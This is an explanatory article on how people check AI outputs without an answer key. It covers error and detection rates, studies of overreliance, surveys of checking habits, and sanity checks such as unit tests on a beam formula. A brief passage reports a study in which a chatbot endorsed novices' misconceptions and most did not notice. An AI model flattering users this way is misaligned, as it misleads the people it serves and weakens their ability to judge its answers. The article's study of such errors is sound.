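# How People Judge Whether an AI Output Is Correct Without Ground Truth

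## Judging an output when there is no answer key

Chatbots and other generative AI systems sometimes produce incorrect text, code and calculations. Developers estimate how often by testing a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a particular piece of work has no answer key to check it against, and has to decide on other grounds whether to use it. Most research on how people make that decision comes from psychology and the study of how people use computers.

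Suppose a tenant pastes a forty-page lease into a chatbot and asks for a one-page summary. According to the summary, either side may end the lease on three months' notice, but the lease gives only the landlord that right. The tenant has not read the lease, so they cannot spot the error. No benchmark can score this summary, because nobody has written a correct one to compare it with, and writing one would require reading all forty pages. A published score for the same chatbot on other contracts helps a little. If it summarized nine in ten correctly, and this lease resembles those contracts, the tenant can infer that the summary is probably right, but they still cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

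The tenant lacks *ground truth*, an independently established correct answer to score an output against. The tenant is the *end user*, the person who receives an output and decides whether to rely on it. A *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use and is responsible for its outputs. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. A lawyer who drafts a court filing with a chatbot is both end user and deployer. The lease summary is also a *one-off task*, work that the user needs done once, for their own case. A deployer who sees thousands of outputs can pay someone to establish ground truth for some of them, but the tenant sees only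 one output and may not learn for years whether it was right.

*Verification* is any act meant to find out whether an output is correct, from rereading it to recomputing it. Verifying some outputs takes far less effort than doing the work itself. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a filled-in grid in a few minutes by confirming that every row, column and box holds each digit once. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies cases like this, where a language model supplies an argument that the user could not have produced but can still test. It counts a check as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a conflict where one exists, however the model answers. Rereading the lease summary doesn't meet this condition, because the false sentence about notice reads as smoothly as a true one would. Looking up the notice clause does, and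 takes little time. But a summary can also be wrong by leaving something out, and to find a missing clause the tenant has to go through the lease, so the summary saves no time.

Whether a full check is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a task in which a reviewer receives a draft with nine financial figures. Each lookup takes 3 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes and could prevent a loss of 600 minutes, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an error in the draft exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%.

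### Four outcomes and the errors that remain

An end user can accept or reject an output, and the output can be correct or wrong. Three numbers determine how common each of the four combinations is. The *error rate*, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the user rejects or corrects. The *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of correct outputs that the user rejects.

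| | Output is wrong | Output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | overreliance: e(1 − d) | sound acceptance: (1 − e)(1 − f) |
| Checker rejects | caught error: ed | underreliance: (1 − e)f |

*Overreliance* has several causes, including automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. *Underreliance* does less visible damage, because it leads people to redo work that was already right. The labels vary between studies. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, count it as a "false alarm" when a participant accepts a fabricated answer, which is the reverse of f.

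After checking, the number that matters to a user is the *residual error rate*, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. It follows from the top row of the table. Accepted wrong outputs make up e(1 − d) of everything and accepted correct ones (1 − e)(1 − f), so:

residual error rate = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose that e is 10%, d is 50% and f is 10%. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and 900 are correct. The checker accepts 50 of the wrong ones and 810 of the correct ones, so the error rate among accepted outputs is 50/860, or about 5.8%. This is slightly more than half the original rate, even though the checker catches half of the errors, because it also rejects 90 correct outputs and so leaves fewer accepted outputs. Those 90 make up most of the 140 rejections. The formula assumes that rejected outputs are discarded. If someone instead repairs every caught error and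 restores every correct output, all 1,000 go into use and 5% of them are wrong. If a checker rejects at random, d equals f and the formula reduces to e, the error rate without checking.

These values are plausible. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the ratings that a panel of three AI agents had given to teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that experimenters had deliberately inserted, with a false alarm rate of 10%. If one rating in ten were wrong, that performance would leave a residual error rate of about 6.5%. Detection rose from 29% for two-point errors to 55% for four-point errors. An error counted as caught if the expert marked disagreement with the AI's rating, but experts seldom went on to revise their own ratings, and a caught error left uncorrected does as much harm as a missed one.

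### Better judgement or more suspicion

A high detection rate is weak evidence of good checking, because a person who rejects every output catches every error, with a false alarm rate of 100%. To separate a checker's skill from their tendency to reject, researchers use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for AI errors. In the theory, each output gives the checker a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong, and the checker rejects outputs for which that impression exceeds a threshold, called the *criterion*. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap considerably. The distance between the two averages is the checker's *sensitivity*.

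The usual measure of sensitivity, which *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) also adopts, is d′ = z(d) − z(f), where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. This d′ ("d-prime") is different from the detection rate d. The checker in the worked example has a d′ of about 1.28. If that person becomes warier but no more perceptive, and f rises to 30%, detection rises to about 78% and the residual error rate falls from 5.8% to 3.4%. But the checker then discards 270 correct outputs in every thousand checked, up from 90. A more perceptive checker who reached the same 78% with f still at 10% would lower the residual error rate to 2.7% and still discard only 90 correct outputs.

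A single accuracy score does not distinguish between missing errors and rejecting correct outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models audited restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The auditors also saw an account of the checks that the recommending system had supposedly done. As this account grew more elaborate, detection of faulty recommendations stayed above 99%, but the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible auditor rejected rose from 58% to 96%. These figures do not carry over to people because the auditors were language models.

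People show a similar pattern. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 participants answers that an AI system had drawn from popular science articles, about 30% of which were deliberately wrong, and asked which were correct. One group could consult the full article, another saw three retrieved passages, and another saw an explanation written by a language model. The paper's average accuracy and acceptance rates are enough to calculate d, the share of wrong answers that participants rejected, and f, the share of correct answers that they rejected. Accuracy is 0.3d + 0.7(1 − f) and acceptance is 0.3(1 − d) + 0.7(1 − f), so accuracy minus acceptance is 0.3(2d − 1).

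| Participants could consult | Accuracy | Answers accepted | d | f | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 11% |
| Three retrieved passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 9% |
| Language-model explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% | 21% |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. They also differed little in sensitivity, with d′ values of roughly 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. These values are rough because they come from group averages rather than individual participants' results, but they suggest that the material people consulted mainly changed how readily they rejected answers. Participants with the passages caught more errors than those with the full article but also rejected more correct answers. Those with the explanation accepted nearly every answer, and about a fifth of the answers they accepted were wrong.

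Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, met the same difficulty when they tried to make people more careful. Their 400 participants answered law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, some of it bad. Three changes to how the advice was presented reduced overreliance, but largely by making people rely less on advice in general, including good advice. To score the changes, Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the admission questions, this ratio is (1 − f)/(1 − d), and checking divides the odds that an output is wrong by the same amount. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so the odds of an error fall from 1:9 to 1:16.2, which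 gives the same 5.8% error rate. Only a plain disclaimer improved the ratio significantly, and only on the admission questions.

### How researchers study the question

Most of the numbers so far come from planted errors. Because the experimenters know which outputs are wrong, they can fill in all four cells of the table, which nobody can do for the tenant's lease. But the method measures only how well people detect planted errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* raises this limit for seeded test cases in general. Irons and colleagues had a model write "plausible but incorrect" answers and then edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail. Mistakes that a system makes unprompted may be easier or harder to spot than these.

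Planted errors are also unusually common. Irons and colleagues and Pak and colleagues both set the share at 30%, and half of the advice was wrong in the admission questions of Bo and colleagues. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe this effect as hard to remove. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyse an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those. As cancerous cells became more common, misses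 fell and false alarms rose. These findings all come from images, and reading a summary is a different task. But if the effect holds for text, a checker's d and f depend on how common errors are, and a detection rate measured with 30% of answers wrong will be too high for a system that errs 3% of the time.

Laboratory participants also differ from the tenant in their task. Their whole job is to mark answers right or wrong, so they will look for errors, while users mostly want to get something done. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that people in cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Suppose that only half of users check answers, that they perform as in the worked example, and that the rest accept whatever they get. Across all users, d is then 25% and f is 5%, and the residual error rate is about 8.1%.

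Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. They also distinguish attempting a check from succeeding at it. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, six also examine verification, and two examine skepticism. A user who accepts a wrong answer may never have doubted it, may have doubted it but not checked, or may have checked and missed the mistake. Researchers who record only the acceptance can't tell which of these happened.

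Logs of what people do on screen can show part of how they judge an answer. In a study by Liu and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, 77 people used a language model to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips, and the researchers inserted false information into its answers. Participants who overrelied heavily on the model pasted whole paragraphs, skipped the initial reading of the task and sometimes accepted false information after visibly hesitating. Logs do not show why people hesitated or whether they silently compared an answer with what they remembered. Think-aloud sessions, in which participants voice their thoughts as they work, provide more evidence of their reasons. However, these sessions usually involve few people, and having to narrate may well make participants check more carefully than usual. Participants also cannot report cues that influenced them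 without their noticing.

Surveys reach many more people but don't observe them at work. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said "always". Different samples and ways of asking could easily produce a gap of that size. Neither figure measures how often people catch mistakes, since "I check" can mean anything from a glance to an hour of research.

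People use fairly few methods to judge an output. They compare it with what they already know, or go by how fluent, confident and polished it seems. They follow its citations or read the explanation that comes with it. Some check a few items and infer the quality of the rest. Others repeat the question to the same model or a different one, search the web, or ask someone who knows the subject. If the output is code or a formula, they can run it and look at the result.

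## How people decide whether to check

Checking takes time, so people first have to decide whether an output is worth checking at all. That decision is a comparison of costs. Let L be the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of checking. With an error rate of e and a detection rate of d, checking prevents an average loss of e × d × L. It is worthwhile when

e × d × L > c

Suppose a chatbot drafts a price list for a client. A mistake would take 8 hours (480 minutes) to fix, and a 10-minute check catches 60% of mistakes. If 5% of such drafts are wrong, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 480 = 14.4 minutes, which is more than the 10 minutes it takes. If only 2% are wrong, checking saves less than 6 minutes and isn't worth doing. The break-even error rate is c/(dL), where c is the time the check takes, d is the share of mistakes it catches, and L is the time a mistake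 takes to fix. Here that is 10/(0.6 × 480), or about 3.5%.

This rule leaves out false alarms. If the user also rejects 10% of correct drafts, and each rejection leads to 30 minutes of needless work, the break-even error rate rises to about 4.5%. The rule also assumes that a caught mistake takes no time to fix, but catching it saves little if the fix takes nearly as much time as the mistake would have wasted. In January 2026, Connext Global surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at work, according to SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight*. Nearly half said that correcting AI output takes about as long as doing the task by hand, and 11% said it takes longer, HR Dive reports.

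It is hard to predict how long checking will take. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It's Erasing Any Productivity Gains* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people generally know when they have finished making something, but it is less obvious when they have checked enough. In principle, users could apply the same rule to decide when to stop. At a 5% error rate, mistakes in the price list would waste an average of 24 minutes per draft if none were caught, so raising detection from 60% to 80% is worth another 4.8 minutes of checking. But few users know their detection rate, let alone how it would change with more time.

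### The error rate people perceive

Users don't know the true error rate, so they act on the one they perceive. Someone who believes that 1% of price lists are wrong expects a 10-minute check to save less than 3 minutes, and skips it even if the true rate is 5%. Experience can also mislead them. If 5% of lists are wrong, a user who checks every list and catches 60% of the mistakes will find mistakes in only 3% of lists. If the missed mistakes never surface, the user may take 3% for the error rate and wrongly conclude that checking isn't worth the 10 minutes.

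A survey by Kelley and colleagues, researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, shows roughly what the US public believed in May 2025. Seventy percent of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. These answers are too vague to put into the rule, since "sometimes" could mean 2% or 20% of the time. They also varied more with people's attitudes than with their use of AI. Users and non-users did not differ significantly in how likely they were to say AI often makes mistakes. But respondents who were very concerned about AI had 4.55 times the odds of saying so of those who weren't concerned, and those who found it very useful had about a quarter of the odds of those who found it useless. Cause and effect could run either way, because people who have seen few mistakes have good reason to find AI useful.

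People who answered the question about checking mostly gave reasons that fit the rule. Some considered the loss from an error. They checked work for clients, or anything that might make them look stupid, but not what they used AI for as entertainment. Others considered how likely errors were. One person always checked after receiving references to works that did not exist, while others stopped checking as their trust grew. A few trusted AI for poor reasons, such as its access to the whole internet. Some also mentioned the effort of checking, saying that the extra step defeats the purpose of using AI.

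While 75% said they check at least sometimes, only 25% described comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine or website. Another common approach, reported by 11%, was to check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. This saves effort, but Kelley and colleagues caution that people who rely on it may skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot. It also limits how much a careful check can achieve. If 40% of wrong outputs look suspicious, and the user checks only those and catches 60% of the errors in them, the overall detection rate is 24%.

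Kelley and colleagues also asked respondents to highlight phrases they liked or disliked in sample warnings. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results", but by only 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes". Some respondents wanted to know how to check and how often AI is wrong, and neither phrase includes that information. The researchers advise against repeating vague warnings to regular users, most of whom already know that AI makes mistakes. But the exercise measured what people liked, and a warning they dislike may still make them more careful. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, a plain disclaimer improved how people used AI advice on one of two tasks.

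### Researchers at work on their own tasks

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to mention. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) instead watched 16 doctoral students and postdocs use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Each participant brought a task they already planned to do with a chatbot, such as finding literature or summarising a paper, and thought aloud for half an hour. The team told participants the study was about how people seek information, and mentioned verification only afterwards, to avoid prompting extra checks.

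The study identifies seven factors that affected whether participants checked a response: the task type, how important they thought checking was, how the benefits of checking compared with the effort, how accurate the response seemed, how much they trusted the tool, whether the response seemed relevant, and whether the conversation was consistent.

Whether participants checked an output depended on the type of task. Participants who wanted literature distrusted the suggested sources and looked them up. Of the three who wanted research ideas, two did not check where the ideas came from. People summarising a paper they knew checked selected points. When the paper was unfamiliar, they often accepted the summary as it was, even though they were less likely to notice a mistake in it.

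These participants regarded verification as part of academic rigour, but six of them put it off until they came to use the information in a paper, thesis or dataset. Waiting can be sensible, because they will discard much of what they find, and errors in discarded material do no harm. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people who postpone checking may never do it. They also cite research showing that information people first took to be true continues to influence their reasoning.

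Participants also let some known errors stand. One doctoral student saw that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model, but left it because the difference did not affect her task. She did check what the summary meant by "prior research", because she needed to know where the paper's data came from. Six participants reported accepting inaccuracies without looking further. An observer therefore cannot assume that someone who accepts an error has failed to notice it.

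Some features of a response made it seem less accurate and prompted people to check it, including bold claims without references, wording that didn't sound like the original authors, and a list that had merged two of the source's items into one. Whether people checked also depended on their trust in the tool, which could change within minutes. A data scientist who had previously received inaccurate quotations looked up a quotation that ChatGPT had taken from a paper. She found its two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph, decided it was correct, and did not check the next two or go back to the one before it.

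One success is weak evidence that the other quotations are right. Suppose she had thought ChatGPT was equally likely to get 5% or 40% of quotations wrong, an average of 22.5%. One correct quotation should lower her estimate only to about 18.5%. Her success was also doubtful, because the quotation joined parts of two sentences and so was not verbatim.

Responses often seemed more relevant than they were, which Visani Scozzi and colleagues call the "illusion of relevance". Chatbots tended to open by restating the prompt, which led participants to expect the rest to answer it. One participant asked about people with a particular impairment and got a response that mentioned the impairment at the top but then gave results about blind people. When a person restates a question, the asker can correct any misunderstanding before the answer begins, but a chatbot goes straight on to its answer. One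 participant had learned to ignore the first paragraph. Source titles could also mislead. One participant had to open a paper with a fitting title to find that it did not address the question.

The illusion also made checking more work. When participants noticed that a response had drifted off topic, they often suspected their own prompt and reread the conversation to find out what had gone wrong. A postdoc looking for papers on storytelling saw that the second response contained none. He reread his first prompt, found that he had also written "narratives", and briefly blamed that. He had to reread more of the conversation before he realised that the first response had mentioned storytelling in its introduction without suggesting any papers on it.

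### Confidence and expertise

People's confidence in the AI and in themselves also predicts how critically they treat its output. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Each person described three tasks and said whether they had thought critically while doing them. They said they had in about 60% of the 936 usable examples. The survey counted setting goals and improving prompts as critical thinking, as well as checking the result.

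Participants rated their confidence on five-point scales. For each additional point of confidence that the AI could do the task, the odds of reporting critical thinking fell by half (β = −0.69; exp(−0.69) ≈ 0.5). A 60% chance of reporting it, for example, would drop to about 43%. For each additional point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, the odds rose by about 30% (β = 0.26), and confidence in evaluating the AI's output had a similar association. General trust in AI had no significant association with reporting critical thinking after accounting for confidence on the particular task.

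Effort followed a similar pattern. In 55% of the examples they rated for effort, participants said that evaluating and checking quality took less effort with AI than without. They reported less effort when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves. These ratings don't show whether AI made evaluation easier or people did less of it.

Someone who has found an AI reliable on a certain task has good reason to check it less, because e is low, so these correlations do not prove that confidence makes people careless. The survey did not establish whether the outputs were correct, so it cannot separate justified from misplaced confidence. Some of the confidence was clearly misplaced, because a few participants believed that AI output is always truthful.

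The finding about self-confidence also fits the rule that a check is worth doing when it saves more time than it takes, because people who know a subject catch more errors. At a 5% error rate, a novice who would catch only 20% of the mistakes in the price list saves an average of 4.8 minutes by checking, so they should skip the 10-minute check. An expert who would catch 60% saves 14.4 minutes and should do it. The output is still just as likely to be wrong if the novice skips the check, so they may need to ask someone else or do without the AI.

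Lack of expertise was also the barrier people named most often in *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had expected time pressure to be more common. It interviewed 129 people who had registered for its courses on using AI, and 62 of them named something that made Claude's work hard to judge. People without technical training could not tell good code from bad, and one person watched gardening videos to learn enough to assess Claude's advice.

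The order of reasons was different among Lee and colleagues' 319 participants. Trust in AI or reliance on it discouraged critical thinking for 83 of them, 58 had trouble inspecting the output, for instance because they lacked domain knowledge, and 44 mentioned lack of time. Trust and trouble inspecting the output overlap, since some participants doubted their own ability and so accepted the AI's output by default. The difference may also reflect who took part. People who sign up for a course on AI probably want to check its work, and will run into the limits of their knowledge more often than people who never try.

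Whether people check also depends on who would bear the loss from an error. One of Lee and colleagues' participants, who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT, left verification to another part of the team. A salesperson with a daily quota said there was little time to think about the results. For these workers, checking takes a lot of time and effort relative to the loss they would personally suffer from an error, even if the error would be expensive for their employer.

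### How far to trust reports of checking

Three of these studies counted people who described comparing AI output with something else, and their figures differ widely.

| Study | Participants | How researchers asked | Described an external check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | 890 US adults | Open question in a survey | 25% |
| Lee and colleagues | 319 weekly users at work | Questions after examples of critical thinking | 36% |
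| Anthropic | 129 people registering for AI courses | Interviews about checking | 51% |

Differences between the participants explain part of the gap. Of the 95 who answered Anthropic's question about frequency, 63 used AI daily, and Anthropic says its figures do not describe AI users in general. The categories also differ, since Lee and colleagues included people who compared the output with their own knowledge, and Anthropic included tests of code. The questions probably contributed too. Lee and colleagues first showed participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code, to help them recognise it in their own work. The examples may have reminded some participants of checks they would otherwise have forgotten, and led others to describe ordinary reading as a check. Kelley and colleagues gave no such examples when they asked how people check, so some respondents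 may have left out methods they use. Their 25% could therefore be too low as a share of people who ever consult another source.

All three figures are probably too high as measures of how many outputs people check. They count people rather than outputs, and someone who looks up one answer in twenty can truthfully describe doing so. People also like to appear careful, especially in an interview about checking run by an AI company. They may remember catching a serious mistake better than the many times they read an answer and moved on. Visani Scozzi and colleagues, who observed participants directly, note that they still missed most quick decisions not to check, because participants never voiced them.

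Surveys of workers have the same weaknesses, and news reports can make their results even less clear. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) takes its title claim from a report by Resume Now, an AI résumé builder that surveyed over 1,000 employed US adults. In the survey, 40% said they review AI output every time and 25% most of the time. The remaining 35% consists of 18% who usually trust the output as it is and 17% who do check it, but only when something seems off.

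That 40% is about three times the 13% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents who said they "always" check. Workers may have more at stake than the general public, and ticking "every time" on a list is easier than volunteering it in one's own words. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 56% of employees have made mistakes at work because of AI, and that 66% have used AI output in their work without evaluating it. That leaves at most 34% who have evaluated every output, close to Resume Now's 40%. People may find it easier to admit to an occasional lapse than to say they rarely check.

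Seniority may matter too. In August 2026, the workplace research company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*). About 33% of executives and 35% of managers said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16% of employees who don't manage anyone. Lee and colleagues' findings suggest that people who trust AI more than themselves check its output less. But Charter asked about trust and did not record whether executives follow AI's advice when they make important decisions.

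Conversation logs record behaviour directly. Anthropic used nearly 10,000 of them for its AI Fluency Index, The Decoder reports. However, the logs don't include checks that users make elsewhere, such as searching the web, opening the original document or asking a colleague.

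## Comparing the output with what one already knows

The quickest way for users to check an output is to read it, compare it with what they already know, and keep it if nothing seems wrong. This *plausibility check* takes seconds and leaves no trace in a conversation log, and people often do it without deciding to. Some users open a source or search the web only after something strikes them as odd.

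To catch an error this way, the user must know something that contradicts it. They must then recall it while reading and notice the conflict, which does not always happen. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Finally, the user must trust their memory over the output. The detection rate d is the product of the chances of these three steps. Suppose a novice knows something that contradicts 40% of wrong outputs, notices the conflict in 70% of those cases, and then trusts their own memory 70% of the time. They reject 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 20%, of wrong outputs. An expert whose chances are 85%, 90% and 92% rejects about 70%.

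Comparing an output with what one already knows can also lead a user to reject a correct output, when the user's memory is mistaken or out of date. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a novice and an expert each reject 5% of the correct ones, both accept 855 correct outputs. If the novice also accepts 80 wrong outputs and the expert accepts 30, about 8.6% of the outputs the novice accepts are wrong, compared with about 3.4% for the expert.

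Users tend to treat the absence of a conflict as support for the output, but how much support it gives depends on how much they know. When the expert finds nothing wrong, the odds of an error fall by a factor of 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. For the novice, the factor is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. Someone who knows nothing about the subject would never see a conflict, so for them the odds don't change. Yet all three have much the same experience of reading an answer and finding nothing wrong. One respondent in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* was more likely to verify an answer the less they could judge it from their own knowledge.

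The novice's suspicion is more informative than their acceptance. They reject 20 wrong outputs and 45 correct ones, so about 31% of the outputs they reject are wrong, three times the error rate among all outputs. Even a novice therefore has good reason to look further when an answer seems odd, but little reason to trust an answer just because it seems right.

### Why wrong answers seem plausible

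Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. The model then writes an answer by producing one likely continuation after another. The likely continuation is usually true if the training text mentions the fact often, but if the fact is rarely mentioned, the model can still produce something plausible, such as a date in the right century for a minor battle. Later training can encourage this kind of guessing. The Learning Agency's *Where LLMs Fail* describes models as optimised to behave like good test-takers, who answer every question even when they don't know the answer.

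A wrong answer can therefore resemble a right one in everything but the fact itself. Models are more likely to get obscure facts wrong, and those are probably also the facts readers are least likely to remember. Better models may not help with this. If developers eliminate mainly the absurd mistakes, e falls, but d falls too because the remaining mistakes are harder to notice.

Some errors still stand out. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on statistics exams and sorted its errors by how easily students could identify them. The model brought birds and fishes into a question about owning dogs or cats, and it objected to an answer of €0.30 where the solution was 30 cents. According to the paper, most students should spot such mistakes, though only after some lost time and confusion. It identifies convincingly worded but wrong explanations as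 a greater concern, because students may absorb them. A student who learns a wrong definition will use it to judge the next answer, and may reject a correct one.

An output can also match what the reader already believes when that belief is wrong. Bo (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave novices a complex problem to solve with the help of a chatbot. One version of the chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and another corrected them. Participants relied too much on the agreeable version's unhelpful responses and performed poorly, but their performance improved with the version that corrected them. Still, 71% did not notice the agreeableness, and participants rated the two versions as equally helpful and reliable. Comparing the agreeable version's responses with what they already believed could not have helped them, since the chatbot was repeating those beliefs.

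### Lay readers and learners

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay readers can tell good medical answers from poor ones. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions from an online health platform. Four physicians rated each answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the team classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them and said whether each was valid.

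Readers accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. If the low-accuracy answers count as wrong and the high-accuracy ones as correct, readers rejected 13% of wrong answers (d) and 5% of correct ones (f). At an error rate of 10%, about 9.2% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. Low-accuracy answers did not make them noticeably more inclined to look for more information. They accepted only 81% of the answers written by doctors, which they also found harder to understand.

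The 13% may understate what these readers noticed. "Low accuracy" included answers that most of the physicians had rated "maybe", and some of those may have been acceptable. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In another test, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know rated the two about the same. The readers were imagining themselves as patients, and someone who actually had the condition might know more about it and read more carefully.

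Learners have a harder task because they use the chatbot to acquire the knowledge they would need to check it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants could use an online textbook and search engines, and they could earn a small bonus for using the button on each response to report problems. On average, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

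Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but probably not many. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the errors are the most likely explanation for such a large gap.

The learners' accounts match the steps of the plausibility check. Some saw no need to consult the textbook or the web unless a response conflicted with what they knew, and as beginners they knew too little for that to happen often. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, so noticing a conflict would not have helped them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, while non-native English speakers and participants with little chatbot experience reported fewer.

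Outside information helps when people don't have to suspect an error before they see it. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants who received search results alongside a model's answers detected hallucinations better than those who received none. Li and colleagues' learners could use a search engine throughout, but they had to decide when to use it.

### Sanity checks

People can make better use of what they know by deliberately testing an answer with *sanity checks*. They can check whether it has the right units, a reasonable magnitude and the right direction of effect, and whether it gives the known result in a special case. These checks rely on general knowledge of how the answer should behave, so even people who could not have given the answer themselves can use them.

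Take a beam of length L that rests on a support at each end and carries a load P at a distance a from the left support. Ignoring the beam's own weight, the left support pushes up with a force of P(L − a)/L. If a chatbot forgets to divide by L, the result is a force multiplied by a length, and the units expose the mistake. Other mistakes need other checks:

| What the answer should do | Pa/L (supports swapped) | P(L − a)²/L² (wrong power) | Right formula, but a misread from the diagram |
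|---|---|---|---|
| Have the units of a force | passes | passes | passes |
| Lie between 0 and P | passes | passes | passes |
| Fall as the load moves to the right | fails | passes | passes |
| Equal P when the load is over the left support | fails (gives 0) | passes | passes |
| Equal P/2 when the load is in the middle | passes | fails (gives P/4) | passes |

A student who tests only the middle position will miss the swapped supports, and one who tests only the left end will miss the wrong power. No such test will catch the misread distance, because the formula is correct, so the student has to check the distance against the diagram.

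People can check answers to everyday questions in a similar way. On a £200,000 repayment loan at 5% a year, the first month's interest alone is about £833, so an answer of £790 a month must be wrong. Over 25 years the correct payment is about £1,169. But £1,250 would also seem reasonable to most borrowers, and only a calculation would rule it out.

Few students mention such checks. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) asked students in a Boston University course on forces in structures what, if anything, they do to check whether an AI response is correct. At the start of the semester, 13% described a routine plausibility check, such as looking at units, magnitudes or directions. At the end, only 5% did. Over the same period, the share who described checking rarely, or only when an answer seemed off, rose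 from 5% to 12%.

The drop from 13% to 5% amounts to only eight students, and some of it may come from how the team classified the answers. Three language models sorted the answers into categories and a fourth settled disagreements, with no human-coded sample for comparison. The models agreed relatively poorly on this category at the end of the semester, when the three put an average of 8% of answers in it. Students may also do sanity checks without thinking to mention them. Some may have moved to a stronger method, since the share who solve the problem themselves to check the AI rose from 25% to 30%.

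Large majorities in both surveys agreed that they can tell whether an AI-generated solution is correct, but nobody tested this. In one section of the course, the instructor demonstrated a set of instructions that turns a chatbot into a tutor. Once a student has a solution, the tutor is supposed to ask questions such as whether its magnitude and direction make physical sense, or which limiting case the student could test. The survey can't show whether this made students more likely to ask such questions on their own.

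Readers can also look for conflicts within an output, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the step before it. This depends more on attention than on knowledge of the subject. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that learners detected more errors involving logical fallacies when the chatbot was less wordy.

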